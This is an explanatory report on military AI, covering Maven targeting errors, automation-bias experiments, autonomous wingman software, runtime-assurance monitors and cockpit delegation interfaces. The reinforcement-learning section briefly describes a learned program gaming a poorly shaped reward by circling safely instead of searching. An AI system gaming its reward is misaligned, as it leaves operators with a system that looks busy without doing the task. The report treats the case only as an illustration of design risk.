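Shabibi also describes a case in which people were hurt even though the software's detection was probably correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said the driver and passengers were farm laborers going home, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but gave the commander no information about who was in it.

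The strongest official claim of a benefit is about saving aircraft, not civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate in May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over Iran. Seck (2026) explains in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that intelligence about Iranian threats often arrives as Top Secret, but many crews can receive only Secret material. People used to take 20 to 30 minutes to convert a warning to Secret and get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. A team of nine used AI "bots" to do this in two or three seconds, with people on the loop.

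An aircraft flying at 300 kilometers per hour covers 100 to 150 kilometers in 20 to 30 minutes, far enough to enter the range of a missile battery that has just switched on, but only 250 meters in three seconds. The claim is therefore plausible, but Conley didn't say how many aircraft were saved. He said the command had data. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how many warned aircraft changed course and how many of those would otherwise have come within range. Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack jet by then, but those losses don't show whether the tool saved aircraft, because nobody knows how many would have been lost without it.

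Even if Conley's claim is correct, it is little evidence on whether targeting should be equally fast. A false warning makes a crew waste some fuel and perhaps miss a task, while a false target can lead to a strike that kills everyone in a building. It makes sense to let machines pass on warnings with little review and still require people to check targets slowly.

### Automation bias and commanders' trust

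Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. People act on bad advice, or they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The CENTCOM personnel who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data made the second kind, which is less visible. They took the absence of a warning to mean that the Minab record was current.

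Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgment, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The experimenters also varied how competent the adviser sounded, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

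In a survey experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the description of the adviser also made a difference. This suggests that a short introductory course might leave air force officers more likely to trust AI too much than no course at all. But the participants had no lives at stake, and the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it did not test the effect of training.

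Experiments with doctors come closer to the work of trained analysts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced readers classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

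In a newer trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases. Doctors who could consult ordinary answers from a language model scored about 85 percent on average, while those given answers with deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 percent. Neither experiment reproduces a headquarters at war, where people have less time and a senior officer is waiting. That pressure could make people check even less, although the consequences of a wrong strike could make some more careful.

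Commanders need to know when to trust a system, and its own confidence rating may be a poor guide. In 2021, an Air Force general described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Livingstone cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, but a commander who knows only its overall accuracy would still trust it far too much in bad weather.

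The Air Force often treats trust as something it needs more of. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. In DASH-3, First Lieutenant Nguyen's trust grew within two weeks. Trust that grows that quickly would be dangerous with a tool that fails rarely but badly, because its users would see hundreds of sound recommendations before the first disastrous one. Brennan wants analysts to know when to question the machine. They would learn that faster from a record of its past errors, sorted by weather and type of target, than from more hours of using it without errors.

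### Remedies and their costs

Showing the age of the data next to each target is the easiest remedy, but Minab suggests that it is not enough by itself. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already issued warnings about old records and commanders proceeded anyway. When much of the data in a target list is ten years old, the warning appears on so many entries that it no longer helps anyone choose which to check.

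The platform could instead block approval until someone confirms an old record against a recent image. Suppose the records for 600 of 1,000 targets are past the age limit and each confirmation takes 30 minutes. Confirming them all would take 300 hours of work, or 15 hours for a team of 20. A commander who wants to strike tonight will be tempted to raise the age limit, so the authority to change it should probably sit with someone who is not responsible for the timetable.

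Requiring a second source would catch errors that a date check misses, such as an analyst's misreading of a recent image. If each of two sources has a 10 percent chance of missing a change and they fail independently, both miss it only 1 percent of the time. If the second source was copied from the first, the chance is still 10 percent. For the school, a web search would have been a separate source, but another military database might have repeated the same label. However, some real targets, such as a hidden missile launcher, may have only one source, and a strict rule would also prevent strikes on them.

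Palantir's change, which has the software re-examine the evidence behind each target, takes reviewers little time and could work well for finding contradictions between records, but only if the software has access to those records. It would still miss an analyst's remark in an unconnected system, just as the staff did. The change also gives reviewers a better reason to assume that Maven will warn them, so they may check less themselves, which would make any error the software misses more likely to get through.

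Slowing approval can reduce overreliance if people use the time to think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task about the nutritional content of meals. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, or had to wait for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so a headquarters might switch off a similar safeguard if it could.

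Delaying a strike matters more for a mobile launcher, which may be gone in an hour, than for a building, which will still be there tomorrow. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when one's own side chose when to start. The planners had a reason to hurry even with fixed sites, because they wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before those forces could respond. That is a good reason to hurry a strike on a command post or a loaded missile site. It is a weaker reason for a lesser building on the edge of a naval base, where the strike could have waited a day for a new photograph.

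Specialists in civilian harm could check targets without being responsible for the speed of the campaign. But a restored CENTCOM team could not review every target at the pace of the first day. Ten people working 12 hours each would have 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and the one remaining specialist would have 43 seconds. The team would have to start weeks earlier or concentrate on sites close to homes, hospitals and schools. Finding those sites would require a map of civilian buildings that is more current than the target list.

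## How an autonomous wingman flies and carries out a task

A headquarters can hold back a doubtful target for a day while someone looks for a newer photograph, but an autonomous wingman flying at 200 meters per second would pass the target before anyone could ask for one. Engineers therefore have to build much of the target checking into the aircraft.

### Two layers of software

The U.S. Air Force divides a wingman's software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable, on its route and clear of hazards, while mission autonomy turns a task into maneuvers and sensor use. According to the slides in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy. Another company can write the mission autonomy, which the manufacturer integrates into the aircraft.

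The flight layer reads the airspeed, altitude and attitude many times a second and moves the control surfaces and the throttle. The mission layer gives it a heading, an altitude or a route to follow. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out tactics for these aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, he calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". The comparison is fair for the controls, since the pilot of a modern fighter also moves a stick while a computer works out how far to turn each surface. But a human pilot would understand what a line of refugees on the valley road meant without any instruction about refugees.

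### Searching the valley

Suppose the lead pilot wants a wingman to find the enemy radar, which has moved since the planners last saw it. The order travels as a structured message that gives the kind of task, the corners of the search area, the permitted heights, a deadline and what to look for. It also marks a zone to avoid around the second missile battery.

An autonomous wingman and the pilot's aircraft need compatible radios and a shared message format to communicate. In *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem*, MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) note that two American fighters, the F-22 and F-35, could not communicate because their data links were incompatible. The Air Force has a standard set of messages for giving machines mission-level commands, called the Universal Command and Control Interface in a brochure from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Where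 two systems use different formats, software can translate between them, and MacAllister and colleagues describe a government-owned tool that generates the translators automatically.

The mission software first checks whether the aircraft has the fuel and working sensors for the task. If so, it plans a route. For example, to cover an area of 20 by 30 kilometers with a camera that images a strip 4 kilometers wide, the aircraft needs five passes of 30 kilometers, which take 12.5 minutes at 200 meters per second. A 3 g turn (three times the normal force of gravity) has a radius of about 1.4 kilometers at that speed, so the four turns between passes add roughly two minutes.

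The mission layer sends the route to the flight layer one piece at a time and points the sensors. During the second pass, the radio receiver picks up a signal that resembles the radar's. One bearing gives a direction but no distance, so a good search program has the aircraft leave its pattern and fly several kilometers to the side for a second bearing. The radar should be near the point where the two lines cross. A 2-degree error in a bearing puts its line about 1 kilometer off at a range of 30 kilometers. The aircraft can then close in for a photograph if it can stay outside the avoidance zone.

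The wingman's report can be as short as the type of emitter, its position, the likely error, the time and a confidence score, with a picture if the link has enough capacity. The pilot sees a symbol on a display. If the network passes the report on, headquarters merges it with other records, and a planner there may treat it as a fact about the valley. Nobody has reviewed the wingman's decision to break off its second pass, although the radar it found might have been a decoy and the real one might have been in the part of the area it never searched.

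In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the two CCA prototypes, from the cockpit, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). The pilot sent an updated mission plan over a tactical data link, and software on the drone turned it into maneuvers and mission steps, according to *ABD, yeni nesil havacılık paradigmasını test etti*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The drone turned orders into maneuvers the same way as in the valley, but the test involved no enemy.

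### The interface the government owns

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines how the two layers exchange information. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes it as a set of standard interfaces and reference code from a consortium that includes the Air Force, with a development kit for companies that write mission software. The government owns the architecture, but the companies own their AI pilots and license them to run on someone else's aircraft.

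The Air Force separates mission software from flight software for two reasons. First, it can change software suppliers without buying new aircraft. The second reason is safety. Anyone who changes the software that keeps an aircraft in the air must show again that the aircraft is fit to fly, which is slow. If the mission layer can only make requests, and the flight layer rejects any that would overstress or stall the aircraft, adding a new search tactic shouldn't require repeating that work. ExecutiveGov reports that the split lets the service update mission software without affecting airworthiness. In its own slides, the Air Force says only that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect. That weaker claim is easier to defend, because a route can respect every limit of the airframe and still lead into another aircraft's path, so someone still has to test the new tactic.

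Claims about how quickly autonomy software can be swapped between aircraft deserve more suspicion. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page for the standard, says users can do this "in hours rather than months". Colonel John Dayton gave a figure behind such claims in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025). He said a swap that once took four months now takes under five hours, but he was describing laboratory results for a human-machine interface. When Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, put another company's mission software on its aircraft, engineers from both firms worked together for several months.

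The search pattern shows why moving mission software to a different aircraft might take months. Suppose the new aircraft is limited to 2 g turns. At the same speed, its turning circle is 4.7 kilometers across, wider than the 4 kilometers between passes, so it overshoots every strip. A standard message can give the software the new turning limit, but someone must still check that the software uses it properly, and do the same for fuel consumption, sensor angles and everything else that differs.

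### The flights of February 2026

Two flights in February 2026 tested the arrangement on prototypes. In the first, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A. *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (General Atomics, 2026) reports that a crew switched on the autonomy from a ground console, and an operator on the ground then sent commands for more than four hours. It says the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy" but gives no figure.

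The other flight, described in Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), used two AI pilots in turn. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and flew a series of test maneuvers. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own software, Lattice, which repeated the maneuvers before the landing. Because both programs flew the same test on the same aircraft within about an hour, the flight allowed an unusually clean comparison. Anduril published no results from that comparison and said only that Hivemind had "performed as expected".

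Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programs, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) that verifying A-GRA with several partners "proves that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The flights support his claim. General Atomics had already done something similar in 2025, when it switched an older jet drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, between two AI pilots in flight. Neither of the February flights shows how well the software fights or searches. Shield AI claims more for Hivemind in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), including rerouting around no-fly zones and finishing a mission without direct human intervention. Those abilities are plausible, but the published accounts of the flight don't report a test of them.

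### Scripted and learned behavior

The mission layer can get its behavior from scripts or from training. A script is a set of rules that a programmer writes, such as "if the receiver detects the radar, fly 8 kilometers at a right angle to the signal and take a second bearing". Engineers can read the rules, predict what the aircraft will do and test each branch. But the rules don't provide a good response to a situation the programmer didn't think of. For example, if two radars take turns transmitting, the aircraft may use up its fuel flying back and forth between them.

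In reinforcement learning, the program practices in a simulator and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more points. Suppose the designer gives 10 points for finding the radar and takes away 1 for each minute and 100 for losing the aircraft. A shortcut through the edge of a missile battery's range saves five minutes but carries a 3 percent risk of being shot down. The shortcut gains 5 points and loses 3 on average, so the trained program takes it. With a penalty of 200, the average loss is 6 points, and the program goes around. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how much risk the aircraft takes, and may never have spoken to the pilot it will fly with.

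Designers often add smaller intermediate rewards, because a program rewarded only for finding the radar may train for a very long time before it receives any reward. Ichaso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls this reward shaping and warns that training still depends heavily on the software design and the data. A poorly chosen intermediate reward can also teach the wrong behavior. If the aircraft gets a point for every minute of signal it records, it may learn to circle at a safe distance and never look for the launcher.

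The two methods work well together. A script can restrict the search to the permitted area while a learned program selects where to search next within it. Public accounts of the February flights don't specify which behaviors were scripted and which were learned.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real jet

The best-known result for reinforcement learning in air combat comes from the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. AI programs from several companies fought one another in simulated F-16s, using guns only. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5-0. If each fight had been a coin toss, the program would have had a 3 percent chance of winning all five, so luck is a poor explanation. Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot, notes that the program also beat the human pilot faster than it had beaten the other programs.

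The simulation favored the program, though. The program directly received exact data on the opponent's position and movement, which Ichaso considers a significant advantage, while the pilot had to follow the other aircraft by eye in a virtual-reality headset. A real aircraft has to work out position and movement from radar, infrared and other sensors that can be late, wrong or jammed. The program also ran on a rack of computers and servers that, as of 2022, would not have fitted in a fighter. Nobody could die in the simulation, which makes it much easier to fly straight at an opponent.

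A real cockpit would have favored the program in one respect, because hard turns can make a pilot black out. The 5-0 score therefore doesn't settle who would win a fight between real jets.

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer could fly it. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the jet had fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The dogfights began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, with safety pilots aboard who could disengage the AI (Strauss, 2024). On 2 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the jet while it maneuvered against human pilots (Easley, 2024). These flights showed that learned software can work outside a simulator. DARPA did not publish a score, so it is unclear whether the software beats good pilots.

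### A simpler controller in reserve

An autonomous wingman has no safety pilot aboard, so other software has to do that job. In a method called runtime assurance, a learned program flies the aircraft while a separate monitor predicts, several times a second, whether the aircraft could still escape danger if it kept going. When escape is about to become impossible, a simple backup controller takes over, makes a standard escape maneuver and returns control to the learned program. American F-16s already carry a similar system for human pilots, which rolls the jet upright and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground.

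This design is easier to test. Engineers can't test a large neural network in every situation it might meet, but they can thoroughly examine a monitor and a backup that only turns away or pulls up, because both are small. As long as those two work, the aircraft will stay within the limit they enforce, whatever the learned program does.

If the wingman flies straight at the boundary of the avoidance zone around the second missile battery at 200 meters per second and can turn at 3 g, it needs 1.4 kilometers to turn parallel to the boundary. One second of delay adds 0.2 kilometers, so the backup must take over at least 1.6 kilometers from the boundary. At 270 meters per second, that distance rises to 2.9 kilometers, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed. If jamming makes the aircraft's position uncertain by half a kilometer, the monitor must add that to the distance too.

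A wider margin is safer but makes the monitor interfere more often. If the monitor uses the worst-case distance everywhere, a valley with boundaries 5 kilometers apart and a margin of 2.9 kilometers on each side leaves no room for the learned program. A better monitor takes heading into account, since an aircraft flying parallel to a boundary doesn't need to turn immediately. This leaves the learned program more room, but the monitor is more complicated and harder to verify.

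Runtime assurance protects only against dangers that have been defined as measurable limits. A minimum altitude of 300 meters is easy to define this way, but a rule against mistaking a farm truck for a launcher isn't, because the monitor would need to recognize trucks better than the program it checks. The monitor's model of the aircraft can also be wrong. Its prediction of a 3 g turn assumes a certain weight, and an error in that weight affects the backup as much as the program it replaces.

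### The crash of April 2026

An error of that kind destroyed a YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026, when the aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. No one was hurt. A joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

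Weight matters most just after takeoff, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground. The lowest speed at which a wing can carry an aircraft rises with the square root of its weight. If the autopilot thought the aircraft was 10 percent lighter than it was, it would put that speed about 5 percent too low. A wrong center of gravity changes how sharply the nose responds to the tail, so a correction of the usual size can be too strong or too weak. (These figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

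Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* distinguishes the autopilot, which belongs to the flight layer, from the "AI pilot". The AI pilot, which worries people more, therefore had nothing to do with the only CCA crash that appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. One crash is too little evidence to judge which layer is riskier, but it does show that engineers still have to verify the flight layer on a new aircraft rather than assume it works.

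General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed in May after about six weeks. Helfrich described the episode as "failing forward" and pointed out that Anduril's aircraft had kept flying. Having two suppliers did help, because the whole fleet would have been grounded if it had depended on a single autopilot.

### When the radio goes silent

A wingman will sometimes lose contact with the people who direct it. A ridge may block the signal, an antenna may fail, or the enemy may jam the frequency, and the aircraft often can't identify the cause. It needs instructions before takeoff for what to do if it loses contact. The table gives one possible set for the search over the valley.

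| Time without contact | Distance flown at 200 m/s | A reasonable response | What the aircraft must manage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 km | Continue the search | Route and terrain |
| 2 minutes | 24 km | Climb, or return to where the link last worked | Other aircraft, known missile batteries |
| 10 minutes | 120 km | Leave by a route agreed beforehand | Fuel, new threats, navigation if satellite signals are jammed too |
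| Rest of the flight | Distance to base | Land at an agreed airfield | Approach and landing, faults on board |

The aircraft needs at least the autonomy in the last column. A pilot could approve every turn while the link works, but if the link drops for two minutes, the wingman has to fly 24 kilometers without hitting a hill. To come home without the link, it needs every skill in the table. The autonomy required therefore depends on the longest loss of link the air force wants the aircraft to survive, even if such a loss is rare. Moving the AI to a powerful computer on the ground wouldn't remove this requirement, because the aircraft would still depend on the link. Ichaso raises that option for fighters and cautions that an advantage in communications is "never absolute nor permanent".

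Some functions, such as firing a missile, can wait for the link to return, so losing contact doesn't by itself require an aircraft that can fire on its own. But if the wingman has to wait, an enemy with a good jammer can prevent it from firing.

Deciding whether a wingman that has lost contact should continue its task or return home is harder. If every wingman turns back after two minutes, the enemy can send them all home by jamming their radio links for two minutes. If they continue, nobody can call them off when the plan changes. How long they should continue depends on the task. A silent search does little harm if it runs ten minutes too long, but a wingman that is jamming radars could disrupt those of friendly forces that have moved into the area. The wingman must also return by a route that friendly air defenses expect, because they could mistake a jet that approaches a base without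 answering the radio for an attacker.

DonanımHaber reports that CCAs still need testing under jamming and after a loss of communications. Until the Air Force publishes the results of such tests, the smooth flights of 2026 are mostly evidence of how the aircraft performs when its radio works.

### The S-70 over Ukraine

On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik drones near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine, possibly after the drone's link failed. The S-70 is a heavy, jet-powered stealth drone that Russia developed partly to fly with its Su-57 fighter. Video shows a missile hitting the drone, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage from territory they held.

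The cause is not confirmed, and Russia has not published an account. The usual explanation is that the operators lost control of the drone and the fighter destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. This fits the video, since a pilot would be unlikely to attack such a rare aircraft on purpose for any other reason. Jamming, a broken radio or a failed flight computer could each have led to what the video shows, and the pilot may also have misidentified the drone.

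These causes call for different remedies. If the radio link broke, a working lost-link routine should have turned the aircraft around, so the routine was either missing or didn't work. If the flight computer failed, no such routine would have helped, because it runs on the same aircraft. Destroying the drone didn't keep its technology secret, because the wreckage fell on the enemy's side of the front.

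### Buying the aircraft before choosing the software

The Air Force awarded its first production contracts for CCAs on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. General Atomics builds the FQ-42A and Anduril the FQ-44A (earlier names began with "Y", for prototype). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, and the long-term goal is about 1,000, Military Times reports. The contracts also pay for engineering development (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*), so the designs are not entirely finished.

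*Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that by September the target had risen to at least 500 aircraft by 2032. General Atomics says it can build up to six aircraft a month, or 72 a year, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*. At that rate it would need about seven years to build 500 alone, or half that if Anduril could match it. Money looks like the tighter limit. The Air Force requested $996.5 million for purchases in fiscal 2027, and each aircraft should cost about a third as much as an F-35, according to Sözcü's *500 adet harp uçağı için seri üretime geçildi*. If that comes to $30 million each, the request covers 33 at most. General Atomics is building at its own financial risk until the government settles the funding.

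The Air Force will choose the mission software later. Six companies are in a six-year pool, and three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) started work at once. After two six-month rounds of competition, the Air Force plans to name one primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full license fee only for software that gives it a useful combat capability. Building aircraft for a year before choosing the software that flies their missions would be reckless without A-GRA. A-GRA reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a weakness found in 2027 could require a sensor or a computer that the first aircraft don't have.

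By September, the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but Anduril was still working toward a true teaming demonstration (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). Flying in formation shows that the aircraft can share airspace safely, but an Anduril executive confirmed that the F-35 pilots gave the drone no tasks (Centrum.cz, *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu*). The FQ-42A had also flown with crewed fighters by then, with teaming trials still ahead (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). Both types were due to take part in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December. A third company, Northrop Grumman, has flown a competitor for later purchases (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*).

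### Wingmen in other countries

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat first flew in Australia in 2021, well before the United States had a CCA in the air. In 2025 an operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, directed MQ-28s in flight, and that December an MQ-28 hit a target drone with a missile. Neither American prototype had as strong a record at the time. Missions in which a Ghost Bat proposes a new formation to its commander are still hypothetical.

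The Kizilelma, built by the Turkish company Baykar, first flew in 2022. By the end of 2025 it had hit a jet-powered target, and Baykar had released footage of two of them flying in close formation, which it said they did autonomously. Video shows the formation flight and the hit, but Baykar is the only source for how much of the flying the software did and how it would cope with jamming.

China has shown more types of aircraft but revealed less about what they can do. Several uncrewed jets appeared at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and the Chinese air force later released footage of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying beside a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage doesn't show who or what controlled the drone. China has also built a two-seat J-20, and the person in the back seat could direct wingmen. Ichaso thinks more complex operations might justify a second crew member, but he calls the reasons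 for the design "opaque".

European wingmen are at an earlier stage of development. Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts* reports steps toward putting autonomy software into European prototypes. The clearest demonstration so far came in 2025, when Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI program fly a crewed Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, with a safety pilot aboard, as on the X-62A. Helsing has also presented its own wingman, the CA-1 Europa, and said it would fly in 2027.

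## How a pilot directs wingmen

A pilot who leads wingmen has to fly a fighter, track the enemy and direct at least one other aircraft at the same time, while a safety pilot in a test aircraft has only one machine to watch. How much attention a wingman needs depends largely on the kind of orders it can accept.

### From steering to stating a goal

The table lists ways to order the search for the radar in the valley, from the most detailed to the least.

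| Kind of order | Example | What the pilot does | What the wingman decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moving a joystick | Corrects the flight path constantly | Almost nothing |
| Waypoints | "Fly to these ten points" | Marks every point, and new ones if the situation changes | How to fly between the points |
| Named maneuver | "Circle here" | Picks the maneuver and the place | Speed, bank and exact path |
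| Task | "Search this area" | Marks the area and any limits | Route and use of sensors |
| Goal | "Find the radar" | States the goal and any limits | Where and how to look |

The search pattern described earlier, with five passes and four turns, takes about 14.5 minutes. A pilot who steered the wingman by joystick would be busy for all of it. With waypoints, the pilot would mark both ends of each pass, which might take a minute at six seconds per point. To assign the search as a task, the pilot would mark the four corners of the area and confirm the order, which might take 15 seconds. These times are guesses. The difference grows if the wingman picks up a signal during the second pass, because a pilot using waypoints has to enter new ones, while a wingman with a search task changes its own route.

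Steering was still common when researchers began looking for alternatives. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that each drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people, all fully occupied, while it was in the air. A fighter pilot can't do that much work while also flying.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five things a person can give a machine: a goal, a plan, a list of things to avoid, a list of things the plan must include, and a set of priorities. The difference between a goal and a plan matters when the order is based on a mistake. If the pilot orders the wingman to find the radar, it may use any permitted method and should drop its search pattern once a signal points elsewhere. If the pilot orders it to fly the pattern, it should finish the pattern regardless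 of the result, or report that it can't.

Priorities are useful when nobody can foresee the situation. A commander might rank finding the radar above saving fuel, and saving the wingman above both. Such a ranking resembles the penalty for losing an aircraft in reinforcement learning, except that a commander could change it before each mission. Miller describes a system of this kind, but it divided up communications capacity on a battlefield, so it is not evidence that pilots could direct aircraft this way.

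### Calling a play

In American football, the quarterback calls a play by name, and every player knows roughly where to run and what to do. The quarterback does not direct each step and also has a job during the play. Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who also worked on the four-function model of automation, built an interface on this idea. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), they call it a delegation interface. Its best-known version is the "playbook".

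The playbook depends on a shared task model, a tree of tasks that both the person and the software use. "Ground attack" sits near the top, for example. Below it are flying in, attacking and flying out, and below those are smaller tasks such as taking off. Miller's prototype, which he developed with Honeywell for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft, works as follows:

1. The operator chooses one of three plays. One of them, "airfield denial", means stopping the enemy from using an airfield.
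2. The software looks up what the play involves. It must include flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include an attack on air defenses.
3. The operator clicks on a map to give four required details: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
4. The operator can add more, such as which aircraft to use or whether they fly in formation, or press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the software.
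5. A planning program fills in the missing steps and checks whether the plan is feasible. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, it reports this.
6. During the flight, another program makes small adjustments and passes instructions to the software that controls the aircraft.

An operator can plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, apparently the play and its four details. The operator can also specify much more, but beyond some point the extra detail is useless. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets the wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, which would be out of date before takeoff.

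In the air, the pilot would use shorter orders. Miller and colleagues describe a pilot who orders an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" and specifies an area. The wingman may then choose its own path and speed. The order is quick to give but imprecise, because it covers every variation of "Reconnoiter" in the task model.

Ordering a play by name can cause trouble if the pilot expects something different from what the software will do. Suppose the pilot orders "reconnoiter" expecting a silent search, but the play allows the wingman to switch on its radar, which reveals its position to the enemy. The pilot could add "no radar" as a constraint, or the designers could create a separate silent play. More plays allow more precise orders, but the pilot has to remember each one and find it on a menu. A playbook with 60 entries might be slower to use than a map.

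Miller and Parasuraman conclude that delegation can improve performance while keeping the workload manageable. That is plausible, but their prototype was for planning missions, so it can't show how busy a pilot would be in flight. In-flight software also has to adjust each play to the current situation. For example, if the wingman is already circling nearby when the pilot calls a play, the software has to skip the takeoff step.

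### Tablets, switches and voice

In the recent American tests, pilots sent orders from a tablet in the cockpit. A tablet can show a map and a menu of tasks, and engineers can update its software without changing the fighter's own displays. But the pilot has to look down at it and take a hand off the controls. A jet flying at 270 meters per second covers about 800 meters in a three-second glance.

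Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, tried a touchscreen in flight and said that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a second aircraft. His company makes the drones that pilots would direct, so he had no reason to exaggerate the problem. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's development division, Skunk Works, said that a touchscreen might be the fastest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state". TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports both remarks.

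Fighter pilots already operate radar and weapons with switches on the stick and throttle, which they can find by touch. The number of switches is limited, so they suit short orders that the pilot may need in a hurry, such as "confirm", "cancel" and "come back", but they are a poor way to draw a search area. Voice commands leave the hands and eyes free, but the cockpit is loud, the radio is often busy, and a pilot in a hard turn can barely speak. The software would also have to read important orders back to the pilot, which takes up some of the time that speaking saved. A combination would probably work best, such as a spoken play, an area that the pilot marked on the map before takeoff, and a switch to confirm.

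Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, worry that 14-inch tablets are too small for all the data wingmen will produce, and that the data will overload the people watching it. One of their suggestions is to connect the aircraft directly to the pilot's nervous system. Even if that worked, it would mostly speed up the last step of giving an order. The pilot would still have to work out what the wingman was doing and what it should do next, which usually takes more effort than pressing buttons.

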